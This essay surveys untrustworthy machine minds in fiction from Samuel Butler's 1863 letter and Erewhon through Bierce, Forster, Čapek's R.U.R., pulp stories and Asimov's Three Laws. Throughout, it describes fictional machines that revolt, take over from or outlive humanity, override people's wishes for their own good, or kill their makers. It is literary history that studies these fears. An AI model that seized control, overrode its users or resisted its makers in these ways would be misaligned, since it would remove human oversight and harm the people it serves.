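# Untrustworthy machine minds in science fiction before 1970, from Samuel Butler to Dune and HAL 9000

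## What counts as an untrustworthy machine mind

Stories about untrustworthy thinking machines predate the electronic computer by about eighty years. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, suggesting half in jest that machines were evolving and would one day rule their makers. Plays, novels and decades of American magazine fiction took up the theme, including Isaac Asimov's robot stories, whose Three Laws of Robotics were ranked rules that put human safety first. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set long after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade that destroyed every computer. The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) introduced HAL 9000, a ship's computer that turns on its crew.

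"Machine mind" is a deliberately loose term for any built thing that a story credits with thought or judgement, whether it walks on two legs or fills a building. "Untrustworthy" is also loose, and means that people who rely on the machine or live under it come to harm through it. The machine need not be malicious, and in some of the best stories it has no fault at all.

### Robots, computers and electronic brains

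A robot is an artificial worker, whatever it is made of. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, or statute labour, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* explains. Karel Čapek used it in a play that he wrote in 1920 and that opened in Prague early in 1921. His robots contain no metal. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the factory mixes paste for a thousand robots at a time in a kneading trough, prepares livers and brains in vats, and weaves nerves in a spinning mill. The general manager describes the result as a worker with "the minimum amount of requirements". English speakers soon applied the word to machines that look nothing like people. The Wordorigins entry *robot / android* traces this use back to at least 1927, and in 1930 Londoners were calling their new automatic traffic signals robots.

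A computer is harder to classify. Lavington (1980), in *Early British Computers*, says a modern computer has two properties. It has an internal store for both data and instructions, whose contents it can change as it works, and it can vary its next action according to the values it meets. When Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist, announced Britain's planned Automatic Computing Engine on BBC radio in November 1946, he illustrated the second property with a machine that does one thing if a result is greater than 7 and another if it isn't. A machine that chooses between courses of action seems to exercise judgement, and Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, shows how much the BBC's later speakers argued about this. The mathematician Douglas Hartree granted the new machines "a limited amount of judgement" but objected to calling them electronic brains, because a programmer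 had to work out every possible course beforehand.

Newspapers from the 1940s to the 1960s commonly called computers "electronic brains", and the name came with large promises. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in The Press, the Christchurch paper that had printed Butler, reported a speech by Admiral Lord Mountbatten to an association of radio engineers. He said that machines then in development would exercise choice and judgement, and that one of them might even play chess. The terms "mechanical brain" and "electric brain" came earlier, according to a contributor to the SIGCIS mailing list for historians of computing. Alan Turing told BBC listeners in 1951 that most scientists probably thought the label "electronic brain" was a newspaper stunt, then spent much of the talk defending the idea behind it.

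Most early robot stories appeared in the pulps, cheap American fiction magazines printed on coarse wood-pulp paper. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pulp* dates the pulp formula to 1896. Hugo Gernsback started *Amazing Stories*, devoted to science fiction, in April 1926, though at first in a larger format on better paper, and true science fiction pulps ran from 1930 to the mid-1950s. One of them, *Astounding*, matters most because John W. Campbell, its editor from 1937, published much of Asimov's robot fiction. The pulps paid badly and bought stories in bulk. Many rogue machines of the 1930s are defeated at the end because pulp readers expected action and nearly always a cheerful ending.

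Hardly any of these writers had a computer to look at. British code-breakers used the Colossus machines in secret during the Second World War. The University of Pennsylvania then unveiled ENIAC, which Science News calls the first all-electronic general-purpose digital computer. In May 1948, *The EDSAC*, a report on a machine under construction at Cambridge, still named ENIAC as the only electronic machine in existence. Commercial deliveries began around 1950. By the end of 1961, American manufacturers had delivered about 7,300 general-purpose computers and nearly as many card calculators and other limited machines, according to Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962). History of Information's *35,000 Computers Are Operational in the United States* gives the figure for 1967. Butler, Čapek and the young Asimov were therefore writing about something that did not yet exist,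 but by the time *2001* was made, its audience's bank might own a computer.

### Six kinds of failure

Fictional machine minds go wrong in ways that have little in common, and fixing one kind of failure does not fix another. Six kinds cover most of the stories from 1863 to 1969.

- *Own ends.* The machine pursues goals that nobody gave it. In Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934) a robot takes over the world and is about to remake humanity in the image of robots when its regime falls.
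- *The letter of the order.* The machine carries out its instructions exactly and misses what people meant by them. Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) starts with a mix-up at a book club and proceeds, in the summary of a chronology from Aberystwyth University, to a death sentence for the kidnap and murder of Robert Louis Stevenson.
- *Unwanted protection.* The machine keeps people safe whether they like it or not. The humanoids of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) guard human happiness so thoroughly that they will tranquillize or lobotomize anyone who fails to be happy.
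- *Corruption.* Somebody has altered the machine's design, or its orders conflict. In *R.U.R.* a scientist secretly changes the formula; HAL, as Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, reads the film, breaks down over a lie in its programming.
- *Owners' use.* The machine works as intended, for owners who turn it against other people. In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953) the state uses its technology to keep its citizens under surveillance.
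- *Dependence.* People hand so much over to the machine that they lose the ability to do without it. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, describes a population that serves its Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence" until no one alive understands the whole of it.

The following sections use these six categories, though some stories fit more than one. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes the trouble in "With Folded Hands" to humanoids that take their directive too literally, which would move the story to the earlier category, "the letter of the order". That reading has some merit. But a clerk with the authority to overrule a record could save Dickson's victim, because the system there doesn't act on any idea of what is good for him. Williamson's humanoids do act on such an idea, and they would subject any clerk who tried to overrule them to treatment as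 well.

*R.U.R.* includes at least three kinds of untrustworthy machine mind. The synopsis in the 1923 edition describes an altered formula (corruption), customers who have long used robots as soldiers (owners' use), and a worldwide revolt whose leaders want the humans gone (own ends). The characters disagree about which kind they are seeing. Occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp, consider it a flaw in the works, and send the robot to the stamping-mill. Helena, a visitor who has come to liberate the robots, thinks it is the soul. The first act doesn't settle whether the behavior is a defect or a sign of will.

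Owners' use is unusual in the list because the owner has every reason to trust the machine, and only the people it is used on do not. Dependence is unusual for a different reason, which is that the machine may work properly for years. When Forster's Machine begins to fail, complaints go to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which forwards them. People get used to the stinking bath water and the defective rhymes from the poetry machine. By the time the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, nobody can repair it.

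Forster's Machine may not have a mind. The inhabitants pray to it and speak of its wishes. The rebel Kuno tells his mother that the Machine "proceeds — but not to our goal", which sounds as if it has ends of its own, but the narrator blames humanity's desire for comfort. The story belongs here because the harm comes from its characters crediting the Machine with judgement and arranging their lives accordingly.

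### Machines that behave well

Alongside the warnings above, science fiction before 1970 had a large and often sentimental tradition of benign machines. L. Frank Baum's Tik-Tok, the copper man of *Ozma of Oz* (1907), cheerfully admits to being only a machine. In the pulps of 1938 to 1941, a man marries the ideal mechanical woman (Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy"), Eando Binder's robot Adam Link appears in what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls an "anti-Frankensteinian parable", and robots in two other stories sacrifice themselves for others. Asimov's first robot, Robbie, saves a child's life. Later examples include Robby in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956) and Mike, the computer that helps lead the Moon's revolution in Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966).

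Powerful computers in fiction could also be kind. Before he became an editor, Campbell wrote "The Machine" (1935), in which a benevolent machine intelligence notices that people are stagnating because they rely on its generosity, and leaves to end their dependence, which no one in Forster manages to do. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), by contrast, favours a world that machines run.

The balance between the two traditions shifted over time. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers*, artificial brains in the earliest pulps tended to go mad and turn on their creators. By the end of the 1930s, sympathetic portrayals predominated. After 1945 the mood darkened again, and most robot stories of the 1950s involve some kind of conflict between people and machines. These judgements are based on wide reading rather than counts, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but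 they cast doubt on Asimov's account of the Three Laws. He said he devised them in answer to a "Frankenstein complex", his name for the fear that a made being will turn on its maker, but the encyclopedia finds little sign of this fear in robot stories from around 1940. He may have had the pulps of his boyhood in mind.

### What would show influence

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this fiction changed what people expected of real machines.

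One kind of evidence for a story's influence is a documented citation, in which a person who built, feared or wrote about machines names the story as a source. Documents can also show influences other than fiction. In his 1946 broadcast, Darwin traced the Automatic Computing Engine to a mathematical paper Turing had published in 1937, and said that Turing was now showing his colleagues how to make the idea come true. A month later, Hartree traced the new computers to adding machines and the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage. Neither account includes a story. Both men may have read science fiction, but anyone who wants to credit the pulps with the British computer has to find a document to set against these.

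The next best evidence is timing. If a belief was absent before a story and appeared after it, the story is a possible cause. The word "robot" is a clear case, since English did not have it before Čapek and it was everywhere within a decade. Fears are much harder to date than words, and they usually have several possible causes. Čapek wrote just after a war of mechanical and chemical weapons, and Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes him on the war's lesson: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Someone who left the theatre distrusting machines may already have distrusted them before the play. The same problem returns in the 1950s, when anxiety about machinery in the genre peaked, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Machines*. The atom bomb was recent, and computers were multiplying from a handful into the thousands.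 The stories, the bomb or the computers could have frightened the public, and the bomb could have frightened the writers as well.

Arguments from timing also need reliable dates, which are not always available. Franklin dates Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", about a chess-playing machine that murders its inventor, to 1909, but the Aberystwyth University chronology gives 1893.

An experiment can separate a story's effect from other causes. Researchers give the story to one randomly chosen group and something else to another, then compare what the two groups believe. With an AI system, they can instead include stories of rogue machines in one version of the training text and leave them out of another. Experiments on readers cannot show how "Rex" affected someone in 1934, because they test present-day readers, nearly all of whom encountered a character influenced by HAL in childhood.

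Resemblance is the evidence people offer most often, but it does not belong with these three. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) puts a screen and keyboard in every home, connects them to central stores of knowledge and even blocks unsuitable material from children. The match is astonishing, but we would expect to find one like it somewhere among thousands of stories even if no engineer had read any of them, because Leinster and the engineers could both extrapolate from the telephone and television. A likeness that we would expect with or without influence is not evidence of influence. "The Machine Stops" is an even clearer example. It now reads like a description of life online, yet Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* reports that critics mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century.

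Hindsight also makes the likeness seem closer. Franklin describes Forster's characters as talking in "chat groups" over an "audio and visual internet", terms that nobody had in 1909, and Jones warns historians of technology against this habit of reading present attitudes into the past. Readers can also overlook what writers intended. When critics in London made too much of the robots, Čapek answered that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", in a passage that Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* reproduces. Lists of science fiction's prophecies also tend to omit wrong predictions. They seldom include John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959), which has programs on packs of punched cards in the year 2044.

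## Machines that evolve, rebel and go mad, 1863 to 1939

Samuel Butler's machines come to rule without rebelling, because people keep improving them and can't live without them by the time anyone objects. Machines that kill came later, with an automaton that loses at chess in an 1899 story and factory-made workers in a 1921 play. American pulp magazines then made the machine revolt a stock plot.

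### How Butler's machines take over

Butler signed his letter of 13 June 1863 "Cellarius". He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, while in New Zealand, and he applied its theory to machines. Butler begins the letter, which his *Canterbury Pieces* reprints in full, by saying that machines had changed enormously between the first lever and the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals had hardly changed at all. He proposed that a mechanical kingdom was now following the animals, as animals had followed plants and plants had followed minerals.

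Darwin's theory needs variation, selection and inheritance, and Butler found a counterpart for each in machines. Makers vary their machines, and usefulness to people determines which ones survive, as natural selection does for animals. New models inherit the form of old ones, including parts that no longer do anything, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table. By the same reasoning, the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

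The obvious gap in the idea that machines evolve is that steam engines don't breed. Butler conceded this in 1863 and drew some comfort from it. He thought machines would need people to produce and repair them, so they would treat people at least as well as people treat sheep, and would not eat them.

Butler gave an answer in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which describes a country that destroyed its machinery centuries ago. Three of its chapters consist largely of "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the country to do so. The treatise's author argues that red clover has a reproductive system even though it can't set seed without the bumble bee. The bee is part of that system, and people are part of the machines' in the same way. He answers the objection that a thimble has never made another thimble by saying that a complicated machine is more like a city than an animal, with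 separate breeders for each of its parts. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, calls this collective reproduction one of the novel's main advances on the letter.

Another advance is that the treatise explains what drives the process. Machines cannot compete with one another, so people do it for them. Whoever adopts the better machine prospers, and whoever neglects machines or sticks with inferior ones falls behind and perhaps dies. For machines to advance, people need only want to avoid ruin. The treatise describes the machines as if they were scheming ("they serve that they may rule"), but the process would work just as well if they had no wishes.

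Human dependence on machines also grows. The treatise says humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every tool, all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. It compares losing steam power alone to doubling the population overnight without any more food. Each improvement therefore makes the next one harder to refuse, and none is big enough to provoke a fight.

The treatise also devotes many pages to whether the machines would be conscious. Its author argues that consciousness appeared once on a planet that had been a hot cinder, so it might appear again in a new form. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots toward the window, and if that counts as low cunning, it is hard to say why a steam engine should have none. When a friend objects that an engine has no will of its own, the author answers that its driver doesn't either, because the driver works for food and warmth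 and stops when they stop, much as the engine does. He fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and he doubts that anyone should ever "repose much trust in the moral sense of any machine".

In *The Machines*, the last of the three chapters, the author's opponents give the clearest statement that all this will happen peacefully. They point out that domestic animals live well. The machines, they say, will rule with a rod of iron but will look after people because they need servants. The change will come too slowly to shock anyone's sense of dignity, and machines and people will never fight. The author doesn't dispute this forecast. He says only that he has nothing in common with anyone who could accept it, and that he would lose all self-respect if he believed his descendants would be anything but human. So both sides in Erewhon expect the machines to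 take power without a battle, but they disagree about whether to mind. Butler had taken both positions himself in the 1863 letter, where he described the kindly rule of the machines and then, two paragraphs later, called for war to the death against them.

### The remedy, and the writer who opposed it

In the letter, Butler urges people to destroy every machine and go back to the primeval condition of the race. He says that if readers reply that this is impossible, they have proved that their servitude has already begun.

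In *Erewhon*, the treatise's author wants to destroy everything invented in the last three hundred years. He would prefer five hundred but accepts the need to compromise. After several years of argument, the parties settle on 271 years, which is just long enough to include a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil war between machinists and anti-machinists cuts the population by about half. During the war, the anti-machinists use every known improvement in weaponry and invent several more. After winning, they burn the treatises on mechanics and wreck the engineers' workshops. Three hundred years later, antiquarians are putting the surviving fragments of machinery in museums, and nobody is tempted to use them.

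Only one Erewhonian seriously tried to answer the treatise. He said that machines are human limbs rather than a rival species, and on this view destroying them would be a kind of amputation. A spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ that people grow in wet weather, and a train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people can own at once. Animals keep their limbs attached to their bodies, but man, a "machinate mammal", leaves many of his lying about.

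This writer also worried that if machines evened out people's strength, the weak would survive and have children, and the human body might become vestigial. Taylor and Dorin attribute this concern about machine evolution to Butler himself, but in the novel the machines' defender expresses it. The defender also classified people by their horse-power. He argued that a banker who could hire a special train had more limbs than a labourer who had only legs, and was to that extent more highly organised, which was why the poor looked up to the rich as dogs look up to people. The joke raises the question of who owns the machines, which was missing from the attack on machines that the Erewhonians preferred.

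Butler had already published this reply himself. "Lucubratio Ebria", which appeared in The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 29 July 1865, corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper" for treating machines as animals. That correspondent was Butler. Four weeks earlier, a London paper, The Reasoner, had printed his enlarged version of the original attack.

### How far Butler was joking

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the machine chapters were meant to ridicule Darwin's theory. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the idea that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He said he had put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd proposition can become with some ingenuity and a little distortion. His intended target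 was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defends religion by comparing it with the course of nature. He had not revealed this because he thought *Erewhon* already contained about as much heresy as it could bear, that an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and that a puzzle is more amusing when left unexplained.

Butler makes the same denial publicly in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he says that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He says he is surprised that no reviewer had spotted the real target of such a "specious misuse of analogy", but declines to name it.

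These statements deserve some weight, but Butler was apologising to a man he revered, which gave him a good reason to call what he had written a joke. He wrote the attack three times in nine years and also rebutted it, which suggests he was doing more than having fun. In the preface of 1901 he says that the view of machines in the second article eventually led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he calls "quite sound". "Lucubratio Ebria" opens with its author dreaming over a glass of hot whisky. But in a letter at Darwin Online, about an article that contained one of its sentences almost word for word, Butler says he wrote with deliberation and "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

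Later readers have also disagreed about the 1863 letter. The online commentary *darwin among the machines* reports that Lewis Mumford, the historian of technology, thought only its closing call to destroy all machines should be taken with a grain of salt.

Mumford's reading seems roughly right for the letter, and one can draw a similar distinction in *Erewhon*. Butler disowned the conclusion and blamed the use of analogy, but he never said which steps were unsound. The steps about consciousness and breeding are analogies, but those about competition and dependence are not. For example, the claim that a country that had developed using steam power would starve without it is about food supply, and doesn't depend on engines resembling living things. This may be why readers could drop the joke and keep the argument, as Alan Turing did when he cited *Erewhon* in 1951, and as Frank Herbert did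 when he gave *Dune* a purge of thinking machines.

Others soon had the same idea. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a Cambridge discussion club. His imaginary device had a brain made of wheels, with bands that tightened whenever two wheels turned together, so that it learned by association. Marshall added that it might build copies of itself, that the copies would vary slightly, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest, so the machines would evolve without human help. The paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it had no traceable influence on fiction. George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), a dialogue on self-reproducing machines, considers mass unemployment and the decay of human minds and bodies. Taylor and Dorin report that Butler thought she had copied from *Erewhon*, though they say the truth is more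 complicated.

### Bierce: a machine that loses its temper

None of these machines physically harms anyone, but the automaton in Bierce's *Moxon's Master* strangles its inventor. The dates critics give for the story, 1893 and 1909, both look wrong. Author Wars' *A Night at Moxon's*, a bibliographic listing, records the story's appearance under that title in 1899 and its change to *Moxon's Master* in 1910. Library of America's *From Ambrose Bierce* (2018) also dates its composition to the very end of the nineteenth century.

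Chess was a natural choice for Bierce's machine, which becomes dangerous when it loses a game. Wolfgang von Kempelen's Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human master hidden in its cabinet, had toured Europe and America for nearly eighty years. Charles Babbage lost to it twice. Edgar Allan Poe, who saw it in Virginia in 1835, decided that it was a fraud, partly because it sometimes lost and he reasoned that a pure machine "would always win".

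Most of the story is conversation. Moxon tells the narrator that a machine thinks about the work it is doing, and when the narrator asks what it thinks with, Moxon asks what a plant thinks with. He once planted a vine a yard from a stake and moved the stake each time the vine drew near, and the vine changed course to follow. After discussing eucalyptus roots and crystals, he explains his theory that all matter is alive and absorbs intelligence and purpose from whoever shapes it, with more complex machines absorbing more. The vine recalls Butler's potato, but no document connects the two, and the theories differ. Butler's machines need ages and whole economies to develop, while Moxon's gets its mind from the one man who builds it, so the plot can give it a grievance against him.

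Moxon goes into the next room to deal with a thumping noise and comes back with four parallel scratches on his cheek, explaining that a machine "lost its temper". The narrator leaves, then returns to find Moxon playing chess against a squat figure in a red fez. The figure shrugs irritably and bangs the table. Moxon calls checkmate and steps behind his chair. Wheels whir, as if a part that held the mechanism in check had slipped, and the figure shakes all over and springs at Moxon. In a flash of white light, the narrator sees Moxon dying beneath the figure, whose painted face looks tranquil and thoughtful, as if it were working on a chess problem.

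Bierce gives two explanations for the killing that don't fit together well. The machine's shrugs and table-banging suggest rage, which would mean it has ends of its own. Its whirring suggests a broken regulator, in which case it was not angry and Moxon's death was an accident. The narrator may also be mistaken about what happened. When he wakes in hospital, Moxon's silent assistant, Haley, tells him that lightning probably burned the house down, and the narrator admits that he is now less sure of what he saw. In the 1980s and 1990s several scholars argued that there was no thinking machine and that the killer was Haley or a jealous mistress, but Library of America notes that few readers have been convinced. The science fiction writer Damon Knight jokingly proposed that the murderer was Moxon's brother's dentist, on the grounds that Bierce never mentions him.

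### Forster: people as livestock

E. M. Forster also drew on Butler, whose influence he acknowledged in a 1951 essay cited by Taylor and Dorin. *The Machine Stops* (1909) develops Butler's comparison with horses and dogs. In Butler's letter, people decide which machines survive, but in Forster's story the Machine also selects people, as breeders select cattle. Every infant is examined at birth, and those who promise to be strong are killed, because a strong person would be unhappy in an underground room. When the rebel Kuno asks permission to father a child, the Committee refuses because the Machine does not want his type handed on.

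Forster also shows how dependence becomes harder to reverse. Airships cross the world on schedule, nearly empty, because keeping the service running is easier than stopping it. His heroine Vashti dislikes her bed, but all beds are the same size, and a different one would require vast alterations to the Machine. People may visit the surface with a permit and a respirator, but advanced people find such visits vulgar. After Kuno's escape the authorities abolish respirators, and hardly anyone complains except a few lecturers who have lost access to their subject matter. When the Machine later breaks down, people no longer have the respirators, the only equipment that might have let them leave.

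Butler had suggested that machines would be kind for as long as they needed human help. Kuno finds the same idea chilling. People now exist like blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, he says, and "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

The story's one scene of violence supports Kuno's view without requiring any malice, because the violence happens during a repair. Kuno has climbed out through an old ventilation shaft and left a hole. The Mending Apparatus sends up long white worms, which seal the leak and drag down everything loose in the hollow, including brushwood, ferns and Kuno. One pierces the throat of a woman who has come to help him.

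Forster's version of Butler's ideas seems to have had little effect on the magazine writers who followed. Engelsberg Ideas quotes the critic K. W. Gransden, who as late as 1962 called it "the longest and most tedious" of Forster's stories.

### Čapek: workers who revolt

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the machine minds are a workforce with a common cause. His robots are cheap labour, and they do most of the work of making more robots, with people filling only the senior posts. The factory's general manager expects them to produce so much corn and cloth that goods will cost almost nothing, poverty will end, and people will work only at what they enjoy. Alquist, the builder, objects that there was some virtue in toil. Instead, workmen in America smash the robots that have taken their jobs, employers arm the robots against the workmen, and governments see what armed robots can do and order more.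 Meanwhile, people with nothing left to do stop having children.

Čapek criticises the idea that labour is merely a cost. The managers have reduced the worker to the traits production needs, and they are surprised when the robots turn out to have others. The robots adopt their masters' contempt for the unproductive. When they storm the factory, they kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. The victorious robots want only to go on producing, and they soon have no one to produce for, so the play is not simply a defence of the working class with robots standing in for workers.

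The revolt also tests Butler's one reassurance, that machines need people in order to reproduce and survive. The robots can't reproduce without a secret formula, which the factory keeps in a safe, and the besieged managers plan to trade it for their lives. But they have nothing to trade, because Helena, the visitor who had hoped to free the robots, has burned the papers, thinking that people may start having children again if no more robots are made. The robots don't understand their dependence on people in time. They kill the men who might have worked out the formula again, and discover afterwards that they are dying out.

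The robots' hostility also has a definite cause, which Čapek explains more fully than Bierce explains his automaton's. At Helena's urging, one of the scientists secretly gave some robots a capacity for pain and irritability. He did so for humane reasons, but those robots came to despise their masters. Taylor and Dorin observe that, of all the writers they survey, only Čapek engages seriously with the possibility of controlling how the machines reproduce.

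### The pulps: mad brains and kindly machines

Magazine stories kept the machines' revolt but dropped most of the reasons for it. Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants", in the December 1926 issue of Weird Tales, is a typical example. Ascher (1962) summarizes the plot in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey for the trade magazine Computers and Automation. A scientist builds a metal brain and makes it conscious by passing "T-waves" through it. While he is away, the brain builds mindless metal giants three hundred feet high and sets out to conquer the world, but it is destroyed before it can. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives two examples of the mad artificial brain, "The Metal Giants" and Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (Amazing Stories Quarterly, summer 1930).

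Hamilton's story leaves out parts of what Butler described in 1872. The brain wakes up complete, with no history, and nobody depends on it, so nothing is lost when it is destroyed. It wants to rule the world only because it has become conscious. Butler's people could see the danger and still be unable to give up their machines, whereas Hamilton's characters need only find the brain and break it. The change replaced a whole society's slow failure with one man's mistake of leaving the laboratory, and it suited magazines that wanted action and a cheerful ending.

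Some pulp writers did keep Butler's version. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), also in Weird Tales, machines stop needing human servicing, begin to design their own offspring, and replace humanity as the next stage of evolution. Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933) treats the idea as comedy. Two explorers find alien robots that have lived in caverns under the Earth for tens of thousands of years, and the robots are amused to hear that human beings think themselves masters of their machines. In broken English, they make the point Butler had made seventy years earlier, that the machine "gets fed and tended under that belief".

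In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (Amazing, August 1932), people and intelligent machines live together on good terms, the people supplying creativity and the machines logic. When invaders from another solar system attack the Earth, the machines design a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one, and so on until the last of the line drives the invaders off. By then the human race is dead, though the machines didn't kill it, and the last two men have consoled themselves that "the children of men still live". Campbell combines Butler's idea of machines succeeding humans with the runaway self-improvement that Wright had treated as a menace, but he presents the succession as an inheritance.

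"The Machine" (Astounding, February 1935), which Campbell published as Don A. Stuart, is the more original of the pair. On a distant planet, a people very like humans build a thinking machine and set it to making better versions of itself. The resulting machine supplies all their needs. They spend their time on games and love affairs, lose their intelligence and their manners, and begin to worship it. Their world resembles Forster's, but above ground, though no document shows that Campbell knew Forster's story. Unlike Forster's machine, Campbell's can see what is happening. It concludes that its help is doing the damage, and it leaves so that they will have to learn to live by themselves again.

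A machine that withdraws for its users' good solves the problem of dependence in a way that nobody in *Erewhon* could, without a war or an argument over which machines to destroy. But this works only because the machine is wiser than the people and acts without asking them. The inhabitants choose neither their decline nor their freedom. In effect, Campbell answers Butler's doubt about the moral sense of machines by supposing that one machine has an excellent moral sense, and the story offers no reason to expect that of the next one.

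### A plot ready for breaking

The robots that appeared in Astounding soon after Campbell became its editor outlived humanity rather than trying to conquer it, and madness plays little part in their stories. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), three robots come to Earth looking for their origins and are surprised to learn that human beings designed them. They had gone into space as companions to people fleeing a dying planet, and only the robots had survived the journey. The robots in Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939) try to build successors before corrosion destroys them, but they fail.

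A young writer in 1939 had good reasons to avoid the revolt plot. It was so predictable that a reader who met a thinking machine on the first page could guess the ending. It also gave a writer who was curious about how such a mind would work, or what it would be like to employ one, nothing to build on, since T-waves explain nothing. And it needed inventors who were clever enough to create a mind but too foolish to take any precaution against it, like Moxon, who sat down to play against his machine even after it had scratched his cheek.

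Hardly any of the makers in these stories built in anything to stop their machines from doing harm. Čapek's locked-up formula was an exception, though it began as a trade secret. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from the early 1940s, put the safeguard inside the robot. According to Groff Conklin, an anthologist quoted by Ascher, other writers' wide adoption of those laws greatly strengthened the idea of the robot as a "nonrebelling servant".

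## Asimov's Three Laws and the ways they fail, 1940 to 1950

Isaac Asimov was nineteen when he began his first robot story, "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid, on 10 June 1939. He was already tired of most of the robot stories he had read. In the 1982 introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he wrote that robots were menaces in most of these stories, but that he liked a smaller class in which they were lovable creatures whom people mistreated. He meant "Robbie" to belong to that class, but as he wrote it he started to picture robots as industrial products. "Matter-of-fact engineers" would design them for particular jobs and give them safety features, as they would any other machine.

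In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), quoted by the University of Michigan, Asimov called the plot of robot-menace stories a "dull hundred-times-told tale" and said he resented its "purely faustian interpretation of science", in which anyone who learns too much is punished. People put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, he argued, so they would hardly build a robot without safeguards. He considered the fear of robots, or Frankenstein complex, a prejudice, and "Robbie" treats it as one. The child's mother worries that "some little jigger will come loose" and the robot will go berserk. Her husband answers that a robot would stop working long before anything could alter its First Law, so harm is a "mathematical impossibility".

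When a magazine first printed "Robbie" in 1940, there was no First Law. Asimov added it later, and it appears in the version collected with eight other stories in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). He credited his editor, Campbell, with drawing the Laws out of his early stories in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell said the Laws were already in the stories.

### A ranking that works by pressure

All three Laws first appeared together in "Runaround", in *Astounding*, for March 1942. In substance they are:

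1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must do what humans tell it, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, unless that would break either of the other two.

Taken literally, the Three Laws form a strict ranking. Any order, however offhand, would outweigh any danger to the robot, and the Third Law would count only when no human's safety or orders were at stake.

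In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the engineer Gregory Powell explains that each of the Three Laws sets up a "potential" in a robot's positronic brain, the imaginary hardware that all these stories share. The balance of these potentials determines what the robot does. An order normally sets up a higher potential than a danger to the robot, so the Second Law usually outranks the Third. But the potentials vary with how urgently someone gave the order, how close the danger is and how the manufacturer set up that model, and the stories are about cases where the usual ranking fails.

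### Why Speedy runs in circles

Powell and his partner Mike Donovan have been on Mercury for twelve hours. The photocell banks that shield their station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their only modern robot, SPD-13 or "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy hasn't returned, and Donovan's radio fixes show that he circled the pool four times in two hours. The men ride out after him on two antique robots that won't walk without a human on their shoulders. Speedy lurches like a drunk, quotes Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

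Powell traces this to two facts that were harmless separately. Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer strengthened his Third Law. Donovan also told him to get the selenium as if it were a routine errand, which left the Second Law potential weak. Carbon monoxide is seeping out near the pool, and in Mercury's heat it eats away iron, which Speedy is mostly made of. He moves toward the pool to obey the order, but the danger grows as he gets closer, and at a certain distance the two laws balance.

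Asimov gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 10 wherever he is, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 1000/r, where r is his distance from the pool in metres. The pull and push are equal at 100 metres. At 50 metres the push rises to 20 and he backs away, and at 200 metres it falls to 5 and the order brings him back. Nothing holds him at any particular point on the 100-metre circle, so he can run round it indefinitely.

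Donovan's first idea is to increase the danger. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, so the antique robots throw jars of it behind Speedy. He retreats from the gas, toward the men, and then drifts back. In the toy version, doubling the danger raises the push to 2000/r and moves the ring out to 200 metres. When the gas disperses, the ring shrinks to 100 again. Powell sees that by working on these two Laws "we can only change the position of balance". A much firmer order might have brought the ring in as far as the selenium, but Speedy is too confused to take orders.

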